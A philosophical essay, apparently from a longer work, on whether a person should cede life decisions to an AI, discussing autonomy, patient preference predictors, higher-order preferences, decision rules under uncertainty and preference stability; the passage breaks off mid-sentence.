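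In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022), Enoch assumes that a life is better, other things being equal, when the person's own values and choices shape it to a considerable extent. Enoch also treats autonomy as a matter of degree that increases with control over one's life. On that view, Maya's brother overstates his point. She still chooses her friends and how she spends her Sundays, and she made one very large choice when she signed. But most of the other large choices of the next thirty years won't be hers. She seems to govern herself a good deal less than she did, though her life may be no less her own in the sense that it suits who she is.

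This result changes if a person prefers to remain self-governing. If deciding for herself were one of Maya's deep commitments, a life under an AI's authority could not fit all of those commitments, however well the AI chose. By signing, she would both lose sovereignty and become alienated from her life. Since Maya prefers to defer, she loses only sovereignty. Because the decision to sign was properly hers, respect for her sovereignty gives other people a reason to let her make it, even though it leaves her with less sovereignty afterwards.

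### Predicting what a patient would choose

Doctors face a related problem when a patient can't decide for herself. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to go on living with a feeding tube.

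In such cases many legal systems ask relatives for a "substituted judgment". *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into the question of what the patient would decide in these circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that others ought to follow that decision. Earp and colleagues report that when it is unclear which treatment is medically better, relatives do only slightly better than chance at guessing what the patient would want.

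A patient preference predictor is a proposed algorithm that would estimate which treatment a particular patient would choose. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, gender and insurance status. The algorithm would base its estimate on the correlations between these facts and people's answers. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) found that no hospital had adopted one in the 18 years since researchers first suggested the idea.

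Philosophers debate whether using even an accurate predictor would respect the patient's autonomy. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) defend its use against six objections. According to several of these, it treats patients as products of their demographic group. They reply that a prediction needn't imply anything about causes. People born in one region may more often refuse aggressive treatment at the end of life, and this can help predict what a patient from there wants even if the region had no influence on her.

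Another critic, Stephen John, argues that decisions about a patient should rest on reasons she would accept. In his example, Jane, an elderly woman and devout Catholic, might think her religion is a reason to choose one treatment over another but her age is not. A predictor would use both. Jardas and colleagues answer that the predictor uses her age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for treating her in a certain way.

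Jardas and colleagues develop the point with an unconscious patient named Tilquin, who dislikes her place of birth and did not want anyone to consider it when making decisions for her. If her surrogate enters it, the predictor has a 75% chance of identifying the treatment she would want, compared with 55% if he leaves it out. They think respect for her autonomy favours entering it. Because she can't exercise control while unconscious, they argue, respecting her autonomy now means making her life go as she would want, and they don't regard her surrogate's reasoning as part of her life. Her wish to have her place of birth ignored may still deserve respect, but in their view it isn't a matter of autonomy.

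In Enoch's terms, they treat the unconscious patient's sovereignty as gone and protect her non-alienation. Schwan had already questioned whether a person's sovereignty ends when doctors judge her incapable of deciding. He imagines Dilara, who has moderate dementia and can't understand the basics of a medical procedure. She needs dialysis but refuses it, saying she would like her blood to stay in her body. Doctors would find that she lacks "decision-making capacity", the ability to understand her options, see how they apply to her, reason about them and communicate a choice. But she has made a decision about her own blood. Schwan claims only that her refusal is a reason not to treat her, and allows that treating her anyway might be right.

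Schwan accepts in *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* (2022), his reply to Jardas and colleagues, that autonomy gives no reason to reject predictors altogether. He thinks that particular uses of them could still violate autonomy, so hospitals would need safeguards. For him, questions of sovereignty arise when a patient near the border of incapacity may still be able to decide something, and when a patient has decided against the predictor.

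### The objection from higher-order preferences

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, bases a general objection on this kind of wish. He uses "second-order preference" to mean a patient's preference about how others work out which treatment she wants. His example is Adam, who hasn't spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say if he is ever incapacitated. Adam then has a severe brain haemorrhage. He would not want life support, but he never told anyone, and his mother is the only relative who guesses correctly.

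If the family respects Adam's wish about his mother, he stays on life support against his other wish. If doctors use a predictor that correctly identifies his treatment preference, they withdraw life support as he would have wanted, but override his wish about how the decision is made. Mainz argues that without evidence about how strong each preference is, there is no principled reason to prioritize the first-order preference. He thinks overriding the wish about the mother would be worse in Adam's case.

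Defenders of the predictor can say that most patients care more about the treatment. Jardas and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 80% of people wanted a predictor to help with their treatment decisions if it made their relatives' guesses more accurate, and only 15% wanted no predictor at all. Mainz uses that 15% to argue against them. If 15% of patients didn't want life support, nobody would think this settled what to do with the next patient. A predictor is meant to find out what *this* patient wants, so it is odd to go by the majority in deciding whether she wants a predictor.

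To avoid that, a hospital could predict whether she would object to the predictor. But the best tool for this might be the predictor itself, and she might object to that use too. Mainz admits that this could lead to an infinite regress, though few people are likely to care about the fifth level as much as the first. Hospitals could escape the problem by ignoring patients' preferences and doing what doctors think best, but that would completely disregard patients' autonomy. He therefore recommends keeping the predictor and finding better ways to take second-order preferences seriously.

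His argument is strongest as an objection to a default. It doesn't show that the two kinds of preference usually matter equally, and the survey suggests that for most people they don't.

### When the algorithm is right

Tomas is 71 and has had a massive stroke. He never said which treatment he would want. But twice in the past year, after reading about programs that predict patients' treatment preferences, he told his daughter Ana that if he couldn't speak for himself, she should decide, not a program. Ana believes he would want a ventilator and a feeding tube. The hospital's program correctly predicts that he would want comfort care only.

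With that knowledge, we can see what Tomas loses under each choice. If the hospital follows the predictor, he gets the death he would have chosen, but the decision is made in a way he rejected. If it follows Ana, the person he chose decides for him, but he may go through months of treatment that he would have hated. Which is worse depends on how much each wish mattered to him.

Nobody at the bedside knows that the predictor is right, and this makes a surprising difference. Borrow the figures from Tilquin's case, so that the predictor has a 75% chance of being right and Ana 55%. Let *T* be how much it matters to Tomas to get the treatment he would want, and *P* how much it matters that Ana decides and not a program. If we can measure both on one scale, following Ana is better when

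$$0.55\,T + P > 0.75\,T, \quad \text{that is, when } P > 0.20\,T$$

His wish about who decides needs to matter only a little more than a fifth as much as his wish about treatment. If the predictor were certain to be right and Ana certain to be wrong, his wish about who decides would have to matter more than his wish about treatment. A preference about who decides can therefore outweigh a preference about treatment quite easily when the other judge is only somewhat more accurate, but much less easily as the gap in accuracy grows.

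The reason for his wish matters too. If Tomas objected because he thought such programs were crude, he had a first-order concern about getting the right treatment, and evidence that the predictor was accurate would address it. Many patients who want their families involved seem to be like this. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement once they learned that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. But Tomas may have wanted the decision to come from someone who loved him and would have to live with it, and a more accurate predictor wouldn't satisfy that wish.

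Jardas and colleagues could say that by following Ana, the hospital would respect one of Tomas's wishes but not his autonomy. That seems wrong, because Tomas did more than express a dislike. While he was still able to decide, he chose who should act for him on a matter that was his to decide. People often appoint a spouse or child to make medical decisions, knowing that a doctor might guess better, and we don't think the appointment lapses when a better guess is available. If the predictor's advantage is modest, the hospital should follow Ana. The case would be weaker if Tomas had only complained about computers once over dinner.

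The choice may be avoidable. In *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, Makins (2024) argues that much of this debate confuses predicting with deciding. He finds that three prominent objections count only against letting the predictor decide alone, and even support giving its predictions as evidence to a human who decides. The hospital could therefore show Ana the prediction and leave the decision to her. She might change her mind, and then Tomas would get both things he wanted.

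This works if Tomas minded a program deciding, but not if he minded anyone consulting one, just as Adam wanted his mother to have no say at all. Once Ana has seen the prediction, she can't easily set it aside. Relatives may also care less about Tomas's wish than he did. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision.

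### A predictor built for one person

Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised predictor that Villiger criticised. Developers would further train a large language model on a patient's emails, posts, medical records and past treatment decisions. The model would estimate which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how strongly she holds each preference. For S, the older kind of predictor might indicate that most young women like her would refuse the feeding tube, while the personalised one might find signs in her writing that she would accept it. Earp and colleagues knew of no formal test of such a system when they proposed it.

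A personalised predictor would address much of the complaint about demographic groups. Earp and colleagues also reply to Mainz that patients could exclude sources they disliked, such as old social media posts. They add that anyone who didn't want a predictor could refuse it in advance, which would itself be an act of self-determination.

That protects Tomas, who spoke up, but it does less for patients who never considered the question, and a predictor is most useful for patients who left no instructions. For people who never consented, Earp and colleagues list several options, from asking relatives to going ahead anyway, without choosing one. They suggest that the system might infer a patient's wishes about the process from her data. But if she would have objected to the system reading her emails, it can find this out only by reading them.

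Sharadin, a critic of both kinds of predictor, asks which emails and posts should count, and how doctors should choose between reasonable versions of the system that make different predictions. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Marchegiani rejects the personalised predictor and proposes a different AI tool for the same purpose. The people who proposed the personalised predictor still defend it in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

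*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) makes the criticism most relevant to Maya. It argues that a prediction, however much personal data it uses, is still an inference about a person's preferences, which differs in kind from a preference that she has formed, thought about and authorised others to act on. This difference would remain even if an AI predicted Tomas's choice perfectly, because he would not have made the choice himself.

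Maya has explicitly permitted her AI to decide in this way, which most incapacitated patients never do for anyone. If Tomas's refusal of an algorithm deserves weight because the matter was his to decide, then her acceptance of one deserves weight for the same reason. But Maya, unlike Tomas, is awake, and at sixty, out of practice and poorly informed about her own heart, she may tell the AI that she doesn't want the operation it has booked. The AI might correctly predict that she would have wanted it when she signed. Her refusal would still be a decision about her own body, as Dilara's was, and so a reason not to operate, even if she had become a much worse judge than the AI.

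## When a second-order preference can settle the choice

At forty-four, Maya still hasn't signed the agreement. The choice is hers to make, which gives other people a reason to respect it, but that doesn't help her decide what to choose. She has a preference about who decides, and she needs to know whether it is strong enough to settle the matter while the results of ceding control remain unknown. Many sincere preferences are too weak for that. For example, someone may like window seats but never choose a flight because of them.

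### Adding up the two parts

Suppose Maya prefers to govern herself. Part of the value of keeping control is then something she can know now, namely how much she values deciding. The rest depends on what follows:

$$V(\text{keep}) = d + r_{\text{keep}} \qquad\qquad V(\text{cede}) = r_{\text{cede}}$$

Here *d* is the value she puts on deciding for herself, and each *r* is the value of the results. Suppose keeping control yields results worth 50. To find *d*, she can imagine that the AI's results are certain. If it guaranteed results worth 55, she would still refuse to sign. At 65 she would sign, and at 60 she would be equally happy either way. So *d* is 60 minus 50, or 10. She has to leave the value of deciding out of the 50, or she will count it twice.

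Now suppose that ceding control could yield anything from 30 to 58. Keeping control yields 50, so the results alone don't determine which choice is better. Her preference settles the choice because it raises the total value of keeping control to 60, which is more than ceding it could yield. She therefore doesn't need to know how likely each result is.

If the range is −100 to 150, the same preference doesn't settle the choice, because 60 is much better than −100 and much worse than 150. Maya would have to value deciding at more than 100 for the preference to settle it. That is more than twice what she thinks all the results of keeping control are worth.

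A preference to defer can also settle the choice. Suppose Maya assigns a value of 10 to having the better judge decide, and ceding control could yield results worth between 42 and 70. Results alone again leave the choice open. Adding the 10 makes ceding control worth between 52 and 80. Even 52 is more than the 50 she would get by keeping control, so she should sign.

| Maya's preference | Results of ceding | Total for keeping | Total for ceding | Choice |
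|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about who decides | 30 to 58 | 50 | 30 to 58 | Open |
| Deciding is worth 10 | 30 to 58 | 60 | 30 to 58 | Keep control |
| Deciding is worth 10 | −100 to 150 | 60 | −100 to 150 | Open |
| Deferring is worth 10 | 42 to 70 | 50 | 52 to 80 | Cede control |

A person can reasonably value deferring apart from its results, because good judgement can lead to a bad result through bad luck, as when a surgeon recommends the right operation and the patient dies. Someone who wants the best judge to decide, as Maya did on her appointments panel, might accept results of 42 if they came from bad luck, but not if the AI was simply a worse judge than she is. So she can add the 10 only if the AI is the better judge, and it was already hard to say what standard would make it so.

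When the preference settles the choice, Maya still doesn't know which option will have better results. The AI might well get her 58 when she would have got 50. But she does need to know how much better or worse the AI's results could be than her own. Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, describes a related proposal from several authors that people can often rank their options without knowing how good each would be to live through.

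The two preferences don't always need the same strength to settle the choice. On Maya's first estimate, a preference for self-government had to be worth more than 19, while a preference to defer would have to be worth more than 52. This is because the worst possibility, −2, is much further from 50 than the best one is. If her own life were dreary and the AI could hardly make it worse, a fairly weak preference to defer might be enough.

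### When the range is too wide

Maya might treat every value from −100 to 150 as equally likely. Ceding control would then be worth 25 on average, so she should refuse. But she should refuse even if she doesn't care who decides, because refusing would then be worth 50, which is still more than 25. Maximin also favours refusing with or without the preference, because the worst case under the AI is −100, and maximax favours signing, because the best case is 150. Under any of these rules, her attitude to risk settles the choice and her wish to decide makes no difference. Treating all the values as equally likely is also a forecast, which she said she couldn't make.

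So far 50 has stood for a life that Maya knows well, but her heart could get worse whoever is in charge. Suppose this would take 20 points off either arrangement, so that keeping control could yield 30 or 50, and ceding it anything from 10 to 58. Her preference adds 10 points to keeping control. If her heart gets worse, she compares 40 with at most 38, and if it doesn't, she compares 60 with at most 58, so refusing is better either way. Comparing the whole ranges would wrongly suggest that her preference doesn't settle the choice, because it would set the 40 she gets if her heart worsens against the 58 she could get only if it doesn't. Uncertainty can stop her preference from settling the choice only when it affects one option more than the other.

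The two parts of the sum may also not be separate, which is a harder problem. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that risk is sometimes part of what makes an experience valuable. Without danger, a mountaineer would have a different experience and would not achieve the same thing. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues, and she can be proud of still caring about her students partly because she might have stopped.

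Randell uses this to argue against a standard method of measuring value with gambles. If someone is indifferent between a trip to Italy and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome (worth 10) and a 25% chance of the worst (worth 0), the method gives the trip a value of 7.5. This works only if the chances themselves neither add value nor reduce it.

Maya's method has a similar weakness, because she found her 10 by pretending there was no risk on the AI's side. If deciding matters to her partly because she might get it wrong and have to live with it, its value will vary with the stakes. Choosing a fund might be worth 1 to her and choosing a career 15. After a disastrous choice, she might think that having made it herself was worth nothing. She can allow for this by giving *d* a range too. When the AI's best result is 58, her preference settles the choice only if deciding is worth more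 than 8 to her, so a range of 9 to 15 would settle it but a range of 5 to 15 wouldn't.

### Giving the preference absolute priority

Some people would refuse to put a number on the value of deciding for themselves. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019) quotes a scene from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* in which a character called the Savage claims the right to be unhappy. His opponent points out that this includes the right to have cancer, go hungry and suffer torture. The Savage thinks about it and claims all of those too.

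Someone who gives self-government this kind of priority ranks her options the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "bacon" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow. Maya would look first at who decides, and would compare results only when her options were equal in that respect. Her preference would then settle every choice between keeping and ceding control, including the one with the range from −100 to 150, and would do so even if the AI guaranteed her 1,000.

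She probably doesn't want to settle the choice by giving absolute priority to deciding for herself. If she did, she would have to turn down a cure for her heart condition if the AI would provide it only in exchange for permanent authority over her index funds. She would also have to spend her evenings reading fund prospectuses, because this would give her slightly more control over her money and no amount of rest could make up for losing it. If she would accept the cure, or stop reading to get some rest, she doesn't give deciding absolute priority.

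A milder rule keeps much of the appeal. Maya could put deciding for herself first as long as the resulting life is good enough, say at least 30. Since keeping control gives her 50, she can refuse to defer without knowing anything about life under the AI. Many people similarly stay in a town they like without investigating every other town, and they don't seem to be making a mistake. Some people will still think it irrational to give up a possible 150 because 50 is enough.

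This rule doesn't help someone who prefers to defer, because she can't know beforehand whether life under the AI would be worth at least 30. Maya can look at her present life and check whether it is good enough. She should still be honest about her heart, because her life has to be good enough over the next thirty years as well as this year.

### Leaving results out

Joseph Raz described another way one reason can defeat others. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong they are. In his example, Ann is exhausted when a friend offers her an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She refuses without working out whether it is a good one, because she thinks she is too tired to judge it and so shouldn't act on its merits.

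Maya could say something similar about the next thirty years. She can't judge how they would go under the AI, so she might leave their results out and choose based on what remains, which is mainly her preference about who decides.

Ann had reason to distrust anything she concluded that night, but Maya's rough limits may be sound. If she has good evidence that the AI couldn't do better than 58, or that it could ruin her, she would be foolish to ignore that evidence just because she can't be more exact. People consider the risk of fire when they buy insurance, even though nobody knows precisely how likely their house is to burn down.

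Exclusionary reasons can also come from promises. A father who has promised to choose his son's school purely for the boy's good shouldn't count a shorter drive in a school's favor, even if it would save him an hour a day. Maya hasn't promised anyone to ignore results, and wanting to ignore them doesn't give her a reason to. She could adopt a policy of giving them no weight, like the policies Bratman describes, but it is hard to see how that could be a good policy for a choice that might shorten her life.

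Exclusion is much more plausible as a demand on other people. When Maya's brother considers trying to have the agreement cancelled, he has a reason to leave his own forecasts out of it, because the decision is hers. Similarly, a polling clerk hands over a ballot without asking whether the voter will choose wisely, though the voter should still think about what her vote might lead to.

Someone who prefers to defer has even less reason to exclude results at this stage. She wants the better judge to decide, and a better judge is one who is better at getting things right. Once a legitimate authority is in place, she may have good reason to set her own opinions aside, as Raz thinks people should. But she first needs grounds for putting the AI in charge, and she can't have them without considering how well it would do.

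### Breaking a tie

Maya might count her preference only when the results favour neither option. If keeping and ceding control would both yield exactly 50, even a preference worth 1 would settle the choice. But she may prefer neither of two lives and still not think them equally good.

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a case in which your mother is in danger from a flood and your father from an avalanche. You can save only one of them, and you have no preference. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. If you considered saving your mother and saving your father equally good, the counselling would break the tie, and you ought to save your father. Most of us would find this absurd. You would prefer to have the counselling, but that preference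 doesn't help you choose between your parents.

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes this attitude as insensitive to "mild sweetening". Someone has no preference between A and B, but prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A. Yet she still has no preference between A+ and B. According to *Hard Choices Made Harder*, this is how ambivalence differs from indifference. A person who is indifferent between two identical umbrellas, by contrast, will take the one that comes with a free pen.

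Suppose Maya would choose a demanding planning job for herself, while the AI would choose a peaceful gardening job for her. She can't say that either job is better or that they are equally good. A mild preference for deciding for herself then improves the planning job slightly without making it the better option, just as the counselling doesn't make it better to save your father. A strong preference might be enough, because a large improvement may settle a comparison that a small one doesn't.

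More information might not help her either, because she could know everything about both jobs and still be unable to rank them. By contrast, when she doesn't know whether the AI would give her 30 or 150, a perfect forecast would solve the problem.

Hare's puzzle arises when someone can't rank two prizes and also doesn't know which of her options leads to which. In one version, a coin toss decides which of two holidays goes into which of two closed boxes, and one box also contains $20. We can build the same puzzle for Maya by supposing that she will end up in one of the two jobs whatever she does, and that a coin toss has already decided which option leads to which job:

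| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control | Gardening, and she decides | Planning, and she decides |
| Cede control | Planning | Gardening |

Hare leans towards prospectism, a rule under which we fill in the missing preferences in every coherent way and check which option is best each time. Suppose gardening is worth 60, planning 40 and deciding 1. Keeping control is worth half of 61 plus half of 41, which is 51, and ceding it is worth 50. If we swap the values of the jobs, the totals stay the same. Keeping control is worth more however we fill in the values, so Maya should keep it.

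Bales and colleagues disagree. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits an action if its consequences are no worse than those of the alternatives however the world turns out. If the coin landed heads, Maya is choosing between gardening with control and planning without it, and she has no preference between those. She also has no preference if it landed tails. So she may sign, although she would like to decide for herself and signing gives her no better chance at either job.

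Hare's answer seems better here. Both options give Maya the same chances of the same two jobs, so she has a small reason to keep control and none to give it up. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) refines his rule to avoid another objection, raised by Martin Peterson.

Even if Hare is right that a mild preference can settle the artificial case, it can't settle Maya's real choice, which has a different structure. Thirty years under an AI's authority is not one of the outcomes she might also get by keeping control. Some ways of filling in her missing preferences would therefore rank ceding control first and others would rank it second, so Prospectism and Competitiveness would both let her do either.

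Leaving options unranked carries a well-known danger. Bales and colleagues describe someone who swaps A for B, pays ten cents to swap B for B+, and then swaps B+ for A again. Each swap seems reasonable to her, but she can keep repeating the cycle, losing ten cents each time. Maya doesn't face this particular danger, because she can sign away the same thirty years only once.

### Wanting to discover who one will become

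Paul proposes that people settle transformative choices by a second-order preference about whether to become someone new. In her view, someone who authentically chooses to become a parent does so to discover a new self and a new way to live. Someone who declines may want to stay who she is, even if parenthood would have made her happier. Predictions of happiness can't decide the matter alone. Paul points out that people seem very content after a frontal lobotomy, but nobody thinks that is a good reason to have one.

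For Maya, the question would be whether she wants to find out who she would become under the AI. Wanting to find out is another second-order preference in the wide sense, because it concerns what she will come to care about. It seems she can know whether she has this preference before she signs, although she can't yet know the value of the life itself.

Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, accepts that curiosity is a fine reason to try durian when it is safe to eat and nothing else is at stake. Curiosity sounds frivolous as a reason to go to war or have a child. If Maya told her sister that she had signed away control of her heart treatment to see what it was like, her sister would reasonably ask whether she had considered anything else.

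Bykvist has a more serious objection. Suppose the discovery is valuable because of how it feels. Maya has never discovered what life under an AI is like, so she doesn't know how that discovery would feel, just as she doesn't know how the life itself would feel. She might guess from earlier discoveries, such as her first months in the planning office. But then she could also guess about the life from similar experiences, perhaps a long stay in hospital, and wouldn't need to appeal to the value of discovery.

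Suppose instead that Maya just wants to know, whatever the knowing feels like. Bykvist thinks this is a much more natural account of curiosity. Maya can be sure now that she wants this, but she has to weigh it against her other wants, including her health and her savings. She also has to ask whether she wants the knowledge for its own sake or for something it would bring, such as a story to tell or a calmer life, and if the latter, how likely she is to get it. Anyone who can do all this weighing was never stuck, so the proposal doesn't help a person who is stuck because she can value a life only by how it feels.

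Paul replies that moral and other objective values matter too, but that they often don't settle such choices. Someone who must give up one life to have another reasonably wants to know what each would be like, so that she understands what she is losing. This is a good defence of caring about how a life feels, but it doesn't explain how a wish to discover what a life is like can replace the missing knowledge.

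Even if the proposal works in general, a taste for discovery doesn't settle whether Maya should govern herself or defer. She doesn't know what she would be like after thirty years under the AI, or after thirty years of running her own life, which might include a heart operation, a redundancy and a move abroad. If she values such discoveries at 10, she should add 10 to both options, which leaves the choice as open as before. Signing may lead to the stranger discovery, since so few people have lived that way. That would favour signing only if she had a taste for strangeness in particular, and such a taste would equally favour other unusual ways of living.

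A wish to stay the same also doesn't settle whether Maya should keep control or cede it to the AI. She could cede control and tell the AI to keep her tastes and friendships as they are, which it might do better than she would. Or she could keep control and change herself into someone she would now hardly recognise. To choose, she needs a more specific wish, such as wanting to discover who she becomes through her own decisions. That wish is already a preference for self-government, and the word "discover" doesn't make it stronger.

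### Ranking one's own preferences

Philosophers and economists have developed ways to write down preferences about preferences. In 1974 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey described a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. If the symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", we can write his position in two lines:

$$\text{smoke} \succ \text{abstain}$$

$$(\text{abstain} \succ \text{smoke}) \succ (\text{smoke} \succ \text{abstain})$$

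Maya could be in the same position as the smoker if she is inclined to sign but wishes she preferred to decide for herself. The notation shows that the two lines don't contradict each other. But the smoker may still light a cigarette, because the second line doesn't specify how much it should count against the first.

The economist Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that people can rank whole preference rankings, for example by how moral they are. This is useful to Maya because she has three options: take advice from the AI and keep control, delegate revocably, or cede control. There are six ways to rank three options without ties. She could put ceding first and advice last because she expects better results from the AI, or the reverse because she wants to decide. When she asks which of the six rankings she would most like to act on, she may choose one that puts revocable delegation first. She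 could easily miss that option while arguing with herself about whether to sign.

Sen's method still gives only an order. If Maya's favourite ranking puts keeping control above ceding it, she doesn't yet know whether she would still favour that ranking if the AI could add ten healthy years to her life. She also needs to know how much she values deciding for herself.

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, calculates the value of a choice by adding the value of the outcome to the value of the act of choosing it. The value of the act depends on what the person turned down. In one example, someone can split money equally, 5 each, or take 6 and leave the other person 4. She may feel proud of choosing the equal split because she gives up 1 to do it. If a third option gives both people 7, she'll take it, but she has nothing to be proud of because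 she isn't giving anything up.

She might therefore prefer not to have the third option, and end up with 5 and her pride instead of 7. If the third option gave both people 50, she would surely want it. At some amount in between she would be indifferent, and Ji uses that amount to measure what her pride is worth in money. It also seems right that choosing has no special value in this model when there is only one option. If one heart drug is plainly better than all the others, Maya expresses very little about herself by picking it herself.

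### What would make her give it up?

Maya's 10 came from a similar question about when she would give up deciding. The same question can show that a preference depended on results all along. Suppose her colleague Owen says he wants to run his own pension, but admits he would sign if he knew the AI would do as well as he does. He is only worried about losing money, and that worry can't settle his choice while he doesn't know how well the AI would do.

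If Maya says she would sign for certain results above 60, she values deciding and knows by how much. She then has to ask whether the AI might give her more than that. If she says no outcome would change her mind, her friends should ask her about specific ones, such as a stroke at fifty that the AI would have prevented, because people often say "never" before they have thought of an example.

She should also consider money, treatment and work separately. Perhaps she would hand over her savings for a small improvement and her treatment for a larger one, but almost no improvement would persuade her to hand over her work. If she set a single figure for the whole agreement, she might refuse help with her pension because of how she feels about her job.

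A preference to defer needs a slightly different question, because good judgement and good results usually go together. To separate them, Maya can imagine a decade in which the AI reasons well but bad luck ruins the results, and then one in which it reasons badly but good luck makes the results excellent. If she would want her decisions back only in the unlucky decade, she cares about results and not about who judges better. If she would want them back only in the lucky one, she does want good judgement to decide.

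We also want some things only if we will still care about them later. Bykvist wants to go on eating fermented cabbage only if he still likes it, but he wants to be honest in future even if he stops caring about honesty. To see which of these her wish to decide resembles, Maya can imagine that after five years under the AI she no longer minds who runs her life, and ask whether she now wants to be in charge even then.

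If her wish is like the cabbage example, losing it would be no worse for her than satisfying it, so she couldn't count the 10 against an arrangement that would take the wish away. Keeping control would then be worth 50 to her and the arrangement between 30 and 58, so her preference would no longer settle the choice. If her wish is like honesty, keeping control is still worth 60 to her, even though she knows that if she signed, she might be perfectly happy that she had.

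## Whether the preference is stable and the person's own

Maya turned to her preference about who decides because she couldn't judge what thirty years under the AI would be worth to her, and she hoped this preference would stay the same while her others changed. Its stability depends on which process we consider, and there are at least four: the passage of time, reflection, new information, and the effects of the choice itself.

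### Time, reflection and new information

Stability over time is the easiest kind to check. Maya could write down on the first of each month how much she wants to decide for herself, and see after a year whether the entries agree. Many preferences would fail this test. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that what people want varies with their age, hunger, and shortages of money or time. It can also change because a decision is getting closer. People plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it is within reach. In March, Maya may firmly want to decide for herself, but on the night before her appointment in June she may want somebody else to do it.

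A preference can also last for decades because nobody has examined it. It is stable under reflection if Maya still holds it after asking where it came from and what she gives up for it, and if she is then satisfied with it in Frankfurt's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common worry about relying on such reflection. If other people have manipulated or oppressed someone, her judgements about her desires may be as distorted as the desires themselves, and what sounds like reflection is often rationalization. Maya might explain at length that she values independence when she mostly can't bear the thought of her brother managing better than she does.

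New information can change the choice a preference supports without changing the preference itself, which makes stability easy to misjudge. Suppose an audit shows that the AI has been recommending one company's drugs. If Maya prefers to defer to the better judge, she will no longer want to sign, because this AI may not be the better judge, but her preference is the same. Similarly, if she values deciding at 10 and learns that the AI would reliably give her results worth 75, she should sign, even though she values deciding as much as before. It would be more worrying if the 10 fell to 2 when she heard that most of her colleagues had signed, because part of her wish to decide would then have been a wish to fit in.

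### When the choice changes the preference

Maya can't test the fourth kind of stability before she chooses, because she has never ceded control. Keeping her monthly record, reflecting for a weekend and reading the audit can't give her that experience. If ceding control is personally transformative, it may change how much she cares about deciding.

Ceding control may weaken Maya's wish for it. Buijsman and colleagues cite findings that doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI systems. If Maya loses confidence in her judgement about money, she will probably be less keen to make financial decisions, whether or not her judgement has got worse. The act of choosing can also change preferences. In experiments that Kanwal and Tran describe, people often came to like an option more after picking it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. So signing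 is most likely to make someone favour ceding control if she was undecided beforehand.

Keeping control can change the preference too. If Maya refuses, the same experiments suggest that she will come to see refusing more favorably. After five years of reading fund reports, she may be proud of her skill and want to keep using it. She may also hold on to control because of the work she has put into it. Kanwal and Tran cite a meta-analysis confirming that past investment makes people persist with something even when stopping would be better.

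A simple invented model shows how much this could matter. Let *d* again be the value Maya puts on deciding. Suppose that each year under the AI takes away a fifth of it, while each year of keeping control moves it a fifth of the way towards 20:

$$\text{cede: } d_{t+1} = 0.8\,d_t \qquad\qquad \text{keep: } d_{t+1} = d_t + 0.2\,(20 - d_t)$$

She starts at 10 in both cases. After five years, *d* is about 3.3 if she signed and about 16.7 if she refused. The fixed point, where another year would make no difference, is 0 under the AI and 20 without it, so her present 10 is not a fixed point of either process.

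Suppose, for simplicity, that she knows the results would be worth 55 under the AI and 50 without it. Today she should refuse, since keeping control is worth 60 to her in total. But in this model, either choice shifts her preferences in its favor, so five years later she will be glad of whichever one she made. If she refuses, she will then value keeping control at 66.7. If she signs, she will think keeping control would have been worth only 53.3, less than the 55 she got under the AI.

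Real people may not behave like this. Losing control might make Maya want it more, as people sometimes want something more once they can't have it. In that case she would regret signing even if the results were good. She doesn't know whether her preference would grow or weaken, or by how much, and nobody has followed people through thirty years under an AI.

### Why later approval proves little

Someone selling the agreement might show Maya a survey in which 95% of the people who signed five years ago say they are glad they did. Before relying on this, she should ask how many of the people who refused are glad they refused. If that figure is also 95%, she has a 95% chance of approving of her choice whether or not she signs, so her likely approval gives her no reason to prefer either option.

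The survey would begin to matter if only 60% of those who refused had been glad, because approval would then be 35 percentage points higher among those who signed. Maya would still need to know what explained the gap. Those who signed might approve more because their lives under the AI went better, or because the AI made them easier to please. The two groups might also have differed from the start, since those who signed probably already disliked making decisions.

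Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same difficulty in law and policy. Officials can try to respect people by asking whether a choice makes those people better off by their own judgement. But Paul and Sunstein argue that for some life-changing choices this standard doesn't identify a single best option, because people might be happy with either one. They think a measure of welfare might settle such cases, despite serious questions about whether the alternatives can be compared. To use such a measure, Maya would have to return to the estimate of results that she couldn't make.

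Approval can also be poor evidence about whether the agreement did a particular person any good. Suppose we know nothing about a man who signed, and think it equally likely that the agreement helped him and that it harmed him. If people approve 95% of the time whether it helped or harmed them, his approval tells us nothing, and we should still put the chance that it helped him at 50%. But suppose that people it harmed approve only 19% of the time. Then his approval raises the chance that it helped him to

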